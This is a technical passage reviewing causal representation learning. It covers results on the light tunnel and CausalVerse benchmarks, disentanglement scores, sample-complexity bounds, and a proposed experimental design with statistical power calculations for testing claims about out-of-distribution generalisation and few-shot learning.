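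CITRIS failed about equally on real and simulated data. The original procedure uses the true factors to choose the best model during training, but the researchers left this step out because a real user would not know those factors. Their checks did not suggest that leaving it out hurt the results. Longer training and several other changes didn't help, and the cause of the failure remains unknown.

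### Noise, software and the limits of the test

Gamella and colleagues conclude that the contrastive method failed because of noise. Its theory can allow for additive noise, but its implementation assumes none, and noise could make the interventions harder to detect. This explanation is plausible, but the simulator also smooths out some fine detail in the ring of reflections, so the real and simulated images differ in more than noise. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test the explanation more directly. Noise is a less likely explanation for CITRIS's failure, because its theory allows for noise and it also failed when there was none.

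Many methods also had no public, well-documented code, so the researchers favoured those that did or whose inventors would share it. They needed the inventors' help to run the contrastive and multiview methods. To rule out errors of their own, they first ran each method on synthetic data like that in its original paper. Preprocessing and network design drastically affected some results. Even a non-zero average in the causal model's noise terms made the contrastive method fail.

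The researchers note that a method that fails on such a simple system will probably struggle on more complex ones, but success here would not guarantee success elsewhere. They also can't rule out that a different architecture or more data would have made the multiview method or CITRIS work. The test covered only one method from each family, so the results are a warning about current practice and don't establish that any family is unworkable.

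The experiment did not include a downstream task, so it does not show whether the learned codes would help with one. A code can mix the factors and still support good predictions, as linear mixtures do when a learner extrapolates to new actions. But if these methods improved a predictor's accuracy on the tunnel's images, their scores in this experiment would give little reason to attribute the improvement to recovering the causal factors.

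### Computer-generated scenes with known causes

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested more methods on more complicated images. Its benchmark has 24 scenes of people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic, with 3 to 129 known causal variables. The images look fairly realistic but lack the natural sensor noise of the light tunnel images. The table gives averages over three scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it passes between materials.

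| Method | MCC | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Changes between domains | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiple views | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Sparse mechanisms | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four causal methods kept most of the information about the factors but did not give each factor its own coordinate. The low MCC is partly unfair to the contrastive and multiview methods, which aim only to recover groups of factors. The data also violated some of the other methods' assumptions. The method that uses changes between domains needs at least $2n + 1$ domains when $n$ factors vary between them, but it had only four. When Chen and colleagues generated a new spring scene with enough domains, the method's MCC clearly improved. This supports the theory, but many applications won't have that many domains.

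Incorrect domain labels harmed this method more than having too few domains. With incorrect labels, its $R^2$ on the scenes of people in rooms fell to −6.77, far worse than always predicting the average. Videos were even harder, and five methods designed for sequences had MCCs of only 0.17 to 0.25 on scenes of a falling object and a robot.

A high $R^2$ is also weak evidence of separation when the factors influence each other. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao and colleagues trained an encoder to capture one of three linked variables. The code predicted that variable with an $R^2$ of 0.998, but it also predicted the other two at 0.75 and 0.80 because they were related to the first. When the researchers mixed the other two variables into the code, those two figures fell to 0.54 and 0.66, so the mixed code appeared better separated.

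A proposed score, T-MEX, tests whether each coordinate still depends on a factor once all the other factors are known, and counts the mismatches with the expected pattern. The clean code averaged 0.12 mismatches and the mixed code averaged 2. T-MEX measures separation more directly than $R^2$ does, but it requires the true factors and depends on the quality of the statistical test.

### The same constraint with different training objectives

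Most causal methods combine a constraint on the code with an ordinary training objective, such as reconstructing the image. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the constraint fixed and changed the objective. Their constraint pulls the distribution of codes towards one that depends on the domain or, in videos, on the previous state. They used CausalVerse's ball on a slope, with 7 variables, and a video scene of a robot, with 57.

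| Training objective | Images: MCC | Images: $R^2$ | Video: MCC | Video: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the input | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Contrastive: pick the true match from several candidates | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Predict which cluster a code belongs to | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Fill in hidden parts of the input | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The contrastive objective did best in both settings. On images, the objective of removing artificial corruption came second, with an MCC of 0.57. In the video scene, the best objective's MCC was more than four times the worst's, although the causal constraint was the same throughout. A difference between two complete methods can therefore be due to their training objectives as much as their causal assumptions.

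Li and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of causal constraints depends on the objective. In their main comparison, recovery of the factors does depend on the objective, but measuring the constraint's effect would also require training with each objective and no constraint. The contrastive objective might recover the factors well without the constraint. Chen and colleagues' contrastive method had an MCC of only 0.29 on the same images of a ball, but this is weak evidence that the constraint helps, because the two methods may differ in other ways.

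Even the best MCCs, 0.62 and 0.36, are far from full recovery. *Causal Triplet* suggests that incomplete recovery matters in practice, since its models generally did better when given the structure than when they had to learn it.

### How much data the representation needs

Identifiability theorems usually assume unlimited data, so they don't establish how many examples a method needs to find the factors. *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues, 2024) gives the first bounds for learning from interventions with finite data. The bounds assume that the observations are a linear function of the factors and that each factor has its own intervention. Each factor the method recovers may still be mixed with its direct causes. The number of examples in the bound grows with the fourth power of the accuracy required, so halving the error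 can take 16 times as many. In the paper's simulations, one quantity in the bound also shrank exponentially as the number of factors grew, so the guarantee requires far more examples for large systems.

In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) obtained a better rate with fewer interventions. They assume that $X = BZ$, where each column of the matrix $B$ gives the effect of one factor in $Z$ on the measurements $X$. Each environment holds several factors constant, and their identities are not given to the learner.

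The cube photographs illustrate the method if we pretend that pixels respond linearly to the factors. Suppose only the lamp and the finger vary in one environment, and only the lamp and the cube's material vary in another. The measurements in each environment then vary in only two directions, and the one direction common to both environments must be the lamp's column of $B$. We can recover the whole matrix by finding the shared direction for every factor, then invert it to recover the factors.

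For this to work, every pair of factors needs one environment that fixes the first but not the second, and another that does the reverse. Ten environments can be enough for 252 factors if each factor is constant in a different set of five. The cube's four factors would still need four environments, so only larger systems need fewer environments than factors. To find which factors affect which others, the method also needs ordinary data at two noise levels, and the strength of the random variation must change between them by a different ratio for each factor.

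With $n$ examples in total, $p$ measurements per example and at most $r$ factors varying in any of these environments, the average error in the columns of $B$ is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{r \log(pn)}{n}}$$

Halving this error takes about four times as many examples, instead of 16 times as many. Recovering the graph of $d$ factors correctly requires the weakest arrow to have a strength of at least the order of $\sqrt{d^2 \log(pn)/n}$. Doubling the number of factors therefore also takes about four times as many examples, if the weakest arrow's strength stays the same.

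These bounds are upper limits for particular methods, and they contain unspecified constants, so they can't be used to calculate how many images a project needs. Lee and colleagues also assume noiseless measurements. In the light tunnel, noise would add variation in directions unrelated to the five controls, and the method would have to separate this from the signal before looking for overlaps. The camera's response to the filter angles also isn't linear.

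The bounds cover the number of examples and environments needed to learn the representation, but not the labels needed for a later task. A causal representation can therefore be sample-efficient for each new task and still require more data overall. For example, AdaRL adapted to new physics in Cartpole from 50 samples, but only after two million steps in other domains.

The light tunnel experiments show how much data learning a causal representation can require up front. The contrastive method did not recover the factors from 60,000 images, while the supervised check needed only 5,000 labelled ones. Gamella and colleagues warn against treating these as competing methods, because only the supervised network had labels. Their warning is reasonable where labels are hard to obtain and unlabelled images are easy to collect. But someone who can set each control separately to create the interventions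 can often record its value too, which provides labels with almost no extra work.

Whether the initial cost is worthwhile depends on how often the representation is reused. Let $N$ be the number of images needed to learn it, $c$ the cost of each image, $s$ the number of labels it saves per task and $\ell$ the cost of a label. The representation pays for itself after

$$T = \frac{Nc}{s\ell}$$

tasks. If 60,000 images cost 1 unit each, and the representation saves 100 labels per task at 10 units each, it breaks even after 60 tasks. If a new camera changes the mixing function after 20 tasks and the encoder has to be retrained, the project will have spent more than it saved.

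## An experimental design that could test the three claims

For each of the three claims, the design below varies how much a code mixes the factors while keeping everything else the same, to find out what produces a causal method's gains. It is an original proposal that nobody has run, although most of its parts come from published experiments.

### Three outcomes

The test of OOD generalisation compares accuracy on shifted data between models that are equally accurate on ordinary test data. Ordinary and OOD accuracy usually rise together, so without this matching a causal encoder might do well under a shift only because it is a better model in general. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports this correlation across architectures, training-set sizes and training times, for example on satellite and wildlife images.

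*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) solves this by saving each model at many points in training and comparing the saved versions that have equal ordinary accuracy. It reports OOD accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. When ordinary accuracy is equal, this ratio ranks models in the same order as OOD accuracy, so the proposed design uses OOD accuracy, which is simpler.

Matching models on in-distribution accuracy can hide a real benefit if disentangling raises both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, so experimenters should also report the unmatched results. The two accuracies usually rise together, but this relationship can reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) attributes such reversals to wrong labels and irrelevant features. The main tests should therefore use correct labels and compare models at several levels of in-distribution accuracy.

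For few-shot learning, the experiment would measure accuracy on a new task with 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 labelled images per class, and the outcome is the whole curve. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) plots similar curves for two networks, one given a disentangled code and the other an entangled code. But the disentangled code came from earlier training on many tasks, so the gap between the curves includes whatever the encoder learned from those tasks.

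The outcome for sample efficiency is how many times more labels a predictor needs with the mixed code than with the separated code to reach the same accuracy a. Unlike the ratio of accuracies that Chi and colleagues used, this measure can't make a code look more efficient merely because it is inaccurate with many labels. Using that ratio, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* found a link between sample efficiency and disentanglement only for some scores on Shapes3D and, to some extent, Cars3D.

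The experimenter should report this ratio with and without the data used to learn the representation. Let K be the cost of those data, measured in labels, and T the number of tasks that reuse the representation. The full ratio is

$$E_T(a) = \frac{K_{\text{mixed}} + T\,n_{\text{mixed}}(a)}{K_{\text{separate}} + T\,n_{\text{separate}}(a)}$$

Suppose the mixed code needs 60 labels to reach 80 per cent accuracy and the separated code needs 20. Ignoring K, the ratio is 3. If learning the separated code took extra images equivalent to 100 labels, the ratio is 60/120, or 0.5, for a single task, and 600/300, or 2, for ten tasks. Some predictors will never reach the target accuracy. The experimenter should record these as needing more than the largest number of labels tried, because dropping them would make the worse code look better than it is.

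### Mixing a code without losing information

The cleanest comparison starts from the true factors, which the experimenter knows from having generated the data. The experimenter standardises the factors, rotates them by several chosen amounts, and trains the same predictors on every version. All the versions contain the same information because a rotation is reversible.

Lachapelle and colleagues chose rotations over other reversible mixtures because a rotation does not stretch the code in some directions and squeeze it in others. That distortion could itself make learning harder. They compared only unrotated codes with fully rotated ones. Testing intermediate rotations would show whether the benefit declines as theory predicts.

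The experimenter can vary both the angle of the rotation and the number of factors mixed together. With two independent factors, a 15-degree rotation lowers MCC only from 1 to 0.97, but DCI from 1 to 0.26 if the probe is linear and its absolute weights measure usefulness. At 45 degrees, MCC is 0.71 and DCI is 0. Because the two scores fall at different rates, it is better to set the steps by angle than by a target score.

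A more useful prediction is how the number of labels needed changes with the number of factors mixed together. Suppose a task depends on three of 100 factors, and the experimenter mixes the factors evenly within groups, with each relevant factor in a different group. The usual estimate of $s \ln(d/s)$ labels for a sparse predictor then gives the following figures, ignoring constants and noise. The last row uses the ordinary least squares figure because no sparsity is left.

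| How the factors are mixed | Coordinates the task depends on | Labels needed by a sparse predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Not mixed | 3 | about 10 |
| In pairs | 6 | about 17 |
| In groups of ten | 30 | about 36 |
| All together | 100 | about 100 |

The experiment should train a Lasso, a ridge regression, boosted trees and a small neural network on each version. Ridge regression is a useful check on the software because rotation should not change its predictions. If they do change, one likely cause is that the software standardised the coordinates again after the rotation, which rescales them when the factors are correlated. Rotation should have little effect on the neural network if it trains by plain gradient descent from normally distributed initial weights. Adam, a common alternative, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its results can depend on the choice of coordinates.

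This comparison needs data with many factors. Shapes3D has six, and by the same estimate a task that depends on two of them would need about 2 labels, against 6 for the fully mixed code. Such a small saving would be hard to detect, and a null result would be weak evidence about larger problems. At least 50 factors would be better, and simulated data can easily provide them.

### Learned encoders

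With the true factors, nothing can go wrong in the encoder. A real encoder may misplace images of new combinations or new factor values, so the design also includes learned codes from these encoders:

- a causal encoder, using both its original code and a random rotation of it
- the same network trained on the same data, including any image pairs or interventions, but without the causal constraint
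- the same network trained only on ordinary images
- the same network trained to predict the factor values directly
- a large pretrained encoder with fixed weights, such as DINOv3

The pretrained encoder is the practical alternative for most users, but it makes OOD results harder to interpret. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* says it is unclear whether newer methods for unfamiliar domains are improving or just benefit from stronger pretraining. Web-scale training data may also already contain the supposedly new domain. To avoid this, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* builds large training sets that exclude the styles of the test images. Newly generated scenes partly solve the problem, since the pretraining data can't contain those exact images, though it may contain similar ones.

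The experimenter should measure how well each encoder recovers the factors before and after the shift. If recovery gets worse, the encoder has failed, and if recovery holds up but accuracy falls, the predictor has failed. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) separates the two in a similar way by fixing the representation, which significantly improved generalisation even for the most basic algorithms. It also concludes that a representation that looks the same in every domain is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

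### The shifts and the causal graph

The design should include all five kinds of shift from the cube photographs: changed input frequencies, a changed mechanism, a reversed spurious correlation, new combinations and new factor values. It should include two versions of the spurious correlation, because separate coordinates should help with only one of them.

In one version, the lamp's brightness depends on the cube's material but doesn't help predict the label once the material is known. A sparse predictor with separate coordinates for material and brightness can then ignore the lamp's brightness. In the other version, the person labelling the photographs is more likely to write "metal" when the lamp is bright. Brightness then improves predictions even when the material is known, so separate coordinates alone won't keep a predictor trained in the ordinary way from using it.

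In both versions, the experimenter should change the correlation in steps, from its training value through zero to a full reversal, to show how strong a shift must be before a method helps. A simulator allows finer control than the natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for when building tests from real data. The experimenter also needs to report results for separate groups of images, because Salaudeen and colleagues found that models that are better on average can do worse on some groups.

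So far the design tests only whether separate coordinates help, which doesn't require a causal graph. To test whether the direction of the graph's arrows helps, some predictors should also receive the true graph and be told which variable the intervention changed. For example, when someone tampers with the sensor under the table, the graph shows that the sensor's reading is no longer a reliable clue to the cube's position but that the finger still is. A control group receives a graph with the same links but randomly directed arrows. If both groups do equally well, the true causal directions did not improve the predictions.

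### What each explanation predicts

If a causal encoder beats the same network trained only on ordinary images, there are at least four possible explanations. The table shows how the gain should change under each one if the experimenter makes a single change. In the causal-direction row, the predictor has the graph and uses it to choose coordinates, so even a ridge regression can benefit.

| Source of the gain | Rotate the code | Replace the Lasso with ridge | Drop the causal constraint but keep the data | Randomise the arrows |
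|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal directions | Disappears | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Separate coordinates and a sparse predictor | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Remains |
| More information about the factors, due to the constraint | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Extra supervision, such as image pairs | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

No two rows are the same, so the four changes together can distinguish the explanations. The results will probably be mixed. For example, if the full gain is five points and rotation removes two of them, separate coordinates account for about two points with that predictor. Dropping the constraint could still leave a code that happens to be well separated, which is another reason to measure factor recovery for every encoder.

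The table leaves out the encoder trained on factor values. If that encoder performs as well as the causal encoder, anyone who can obtain those values has little reason to use the causal method.

### Datasets that fit the design

In *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026) reviewed the datasets and scores that researchers use for causal representation learning. They want a dataset to have enough variables, a realistic subject, confounders and the three basic causal patterns: a chain (A causes B, which causes C), a fork (B causes both A and C) and a collider (A and C both cause B). None of the common datasets they examined meets all these requirements.

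For real images, most studies use subsets of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The two most common subsets each have only four binary variables, and their causal graphs are disputed. One graph has gender as a cause of open eyes, which is hard to defend. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed also reject age as a cause of baldness because some young people are bald, but this objection is weak, since a cause only has to change the probability of its effect. A more serious problem is that the graph with age and baldness implies that age and gender are independent, while a statistical test found that they are related in the photographs. An unmeasured common cause or the way people become celebrities could explain this relationship.

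The synthetic alternatives have known graphs but are small. Pendulum contains images of a pendulum and its shadow, and has four numerical factors but no chain in its graph. Flow Noise contains images of water flowing from a container. It also has four numerical factors but no fork in its graph, and neither dataset has confounders.

| Dataset | Main advantage | Main limitation | Use in this design |
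|---|---|---|---|
| CausalVerse | Experimenters can change the graph, domains and interventions | Computer-generated images | Main tests of learned encoders |
| Light tunnel | Real camera and known settings | Five factors | Check on real images |
| CANDLE | Known factors that share a confounder | No factor causes another | Tests of a causal/confounder split |
| Pendulum and Flow Noise | Known causal links | Few factors, no confounders | Checking software |
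| CelebA subsets | Real photographs | Doubtful graphs, two-valued variables | None |

CausalVerse, by Chen and colleagues, is the best fit because users can adapt its scenes to the assumptions of a particular method. An experimenter can first satisfy those assumptions and then break them one at a time. The larger scenes also have enough variables for a sparse predictor to make a noticeable difference.

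### Scores for factor recovery

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed recommend five disentanglement scores, including DCI and the interventional robustness score (IRS). IRS measures whether the part of a code that represents one factor stays stable when other factors change. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) warns against using IRS when factors cause one another. Moving the finger also moves the cube, so a correct code for the cube has to change, and this would wrongly lower its IRS. IRS is safer for CANDLE, where the factors have no direct causal links. It could also work in a simulator that can move the finger while holding the cube still.

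The proposed design uses DCI, MCC and R, the average correlation between each true factor and the best linear prediction of it from the whole code. Lachapelle and colleagues note that MCC can never exceed R, so a high R with a low MCC means the code contains the factors but mixes them. Because correlated factors inflate MCC, the experimenter should compute MCC on extra images with independently drawn factors.

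Scores can also depend on which coordinate is paired with which factor. For one β-VAE that Sadeghi and Abd Almageed trained on Flow Noise, an information-based score called MIC ranged from 13 to 67 per cent across pairings. The experimenter should choose the pairing on ordinary validation images and keep it after the shift, because a new pairing could hide that a coordinate no longer tracks the factor the predictor relies on.

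Sadeghi and Abd Almageed also propose combining all aspects of performance into a single number, the area of a modified radar plot. The normalised area, by their formula, is the average of the individual scores. In their example, four of the eight scores measure image reconstruction or the quality of generated images, and CausalVAE, a causal version of the VAE, ranks last of three models overall despite having by far the best MIC. A combined score would be misleading here because the downstream predictors don't use the generated images.

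### Model selection and tuning

The experiment should not use labels from the test domain to choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe two legitimate alternatives. The first chooses the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and chooses the settings that work best on the omitted domains. The proposed design uses the first method for the main analysis and the second as a check. It also uses several test domains, as Yu recommends.

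In a few-shot test, a predictor trained on 10 labels has used 1,010 if its penalty was chosen with 1,000 more. The penalty should instead be chosen by cross-validation within the 10 labels or set to a value fixed on earlier tasks.

Every method also needs the same tuning budget. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings per algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, because one lucky search can make a method look better than it is. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* plots the test score of the best setting found so far against the number tried. The same plot would show whether a causal method is better or needs more tuning to reach the same accuracy.

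Experimenters should report all the final runs, including failures. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed ran the published CausalVAE code ten times on Pendulum and got an average MIC of 69.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 21.7, compared with 95.1 and 2.4 in the original paper. Without the best and worst runs, the average was 74.7. Those two runs must therefore have scored about 93 between them, and since the top five averaged 81.2, the worst can't have scored much more than 12. With this much variation, estimating the average to within 5 points would take about 72 runs.

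### How many runs are enough

Runs of the same model on different datasets are not independent, so they carry less information than their number suggests. For n runs in clusters of m, the equivalent number of independent runs is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between clusters. Ness and colleagues had twelve runs in clusters of three. With ρ = 0.8, those runs carry about as much information as 12/2.6 ≈ 4.6 independent runs.

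This value of ρ is realistic, since the published results give estimates of 0.81 for the separation score and 0.73 for the absolute loss of accuracy. For a correlation between two clustered measurements, the product of these estimates, 0.59, is a better choice and gives about 5.5 independent runs. Four models are too few to estimate any of these values precisely, but the number of independent runs is close to five in both cases.

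The published correlation of 0.82 is then much less certain. Fisher's z-transform, a standard method for correlations, gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.47 to 0.95 for twelve independent runs. For 4.6 runs the interval is −0.37 to 0.99, and for 5.5 it is −0.08 to 0.98. The intervals are rough with so few runs, but the two wider ones include zero.

To detect a true correlation r with 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent level, a study needs about

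$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2$$

independent runs, which is 29 for r = 0.5. In clusters of three with ρ = 0.8, this becomes about 75 runs from 25 models. Testing the same four models on more datasets would not be enough. If ρ stays at 0.8, the equivalent number of independent runs can never exceed 4/0.8, or 5.

The proposed design mostly avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same code. Each random seed produces one encoder and one set of tasks. For each task, the experimenter subtracts the rotated code's accuracy from the original's, then averages these differences to get one value per seed. These values are independent within a scene, but a conclusion about scenes in general still depends on how many scenes the study includes.

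The experimenter also has to decide in advance how large a benefit would be useful. Reasonable margins might be 2 percentage points of accuracy and the mixed code needing 25 per cent more labels. The benefit is useful if the whole 95 per cent interval lies above the margin, and the study has found no useful benefit if the whole interval lies below it. An interval that includes the margin leaves the question open, even when the result is not statistically significant.

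If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, about 20 seeds give 80 per cent power to rule out a 2-point benefit when there is no true effect. For example, an observed gain of 0.5 points would have an interval from −0.9 to 1.9. The standard deviation here is assumed, so a small pilot study should measure it.

Six shifts (counting both versions of the spurious correlation) and four predictors give 24 comparisons for OOD accuracy alone, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance. The experimenter should therefore name one main comparison per claim before starting. For OOD accuracy, this could be the comparison that uses the Lasso under the version of the reversed correlation that adds nothing to the material.

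The experiment needs a manageable amount of compute. Each scene needs three training sets: one with the spurious correlation, one with missing combinations and one with a restricted range of values. Four encoders, each with 20 tuning runs and 20 final seeds per training set, require 4 × 3 × 40, or 480, trained encoders per scene, compared with the 45,900 networks that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained.

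### A cheap first step

A smaller experiment could reuse the published code of Ness and colleagues, who correlated separation with performance across four models. It would instead switch the separation mechanism on and off within CaaM, CausalAdv and DICE. It would train each version both with and without attacked images, to distinguish the effect of separation from that of adversarial training. Training lengths would also need to match, since the original study trained DICE for up to 250 passes through the data but CaaM and CausalAdv for 120.

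To test OOD accuracy, the experimenter adds a coloured border to every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image. In 90 per cent of the training images the colour matches the class, and in the test images it matches a different class. Because the confounder is known, the experimenter can check the causal/confounder split by testing whether a probe can read the border colour from the causal part of the code. This check should use images with randomly coloured borders, because otherwise the probe could predict the likely colour from the class.

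To test few-shot learning, the models train on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes. New predictors then learn the other 20 classes from 1 to 100 labelled images per class, using only the causal part of the code. The curves of accuracy against number of labels also give the ratio of labels that the models need for equal accuracy. This ratio measures sample efficiency, so the experiment covers all three outcomes.

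CAMA has no equally simple switch, and its low accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 makes matching impractical. It can still serve as a reference on MNIST, trained once with attacked images and once without. With five seeds per configuration, the experiment takes 180 runs for the other three models and 10 for CAMA.

Five seeds are enough to detect only a large effect. If the standard deviation is again 3 points, the 95 per cent interval extends 3.7 points either side of the average. A gain of 10 points would stand out, but if the result were near zero, it would take the larger number of seeds to rule out a useful benefit of 2 or 3 points.
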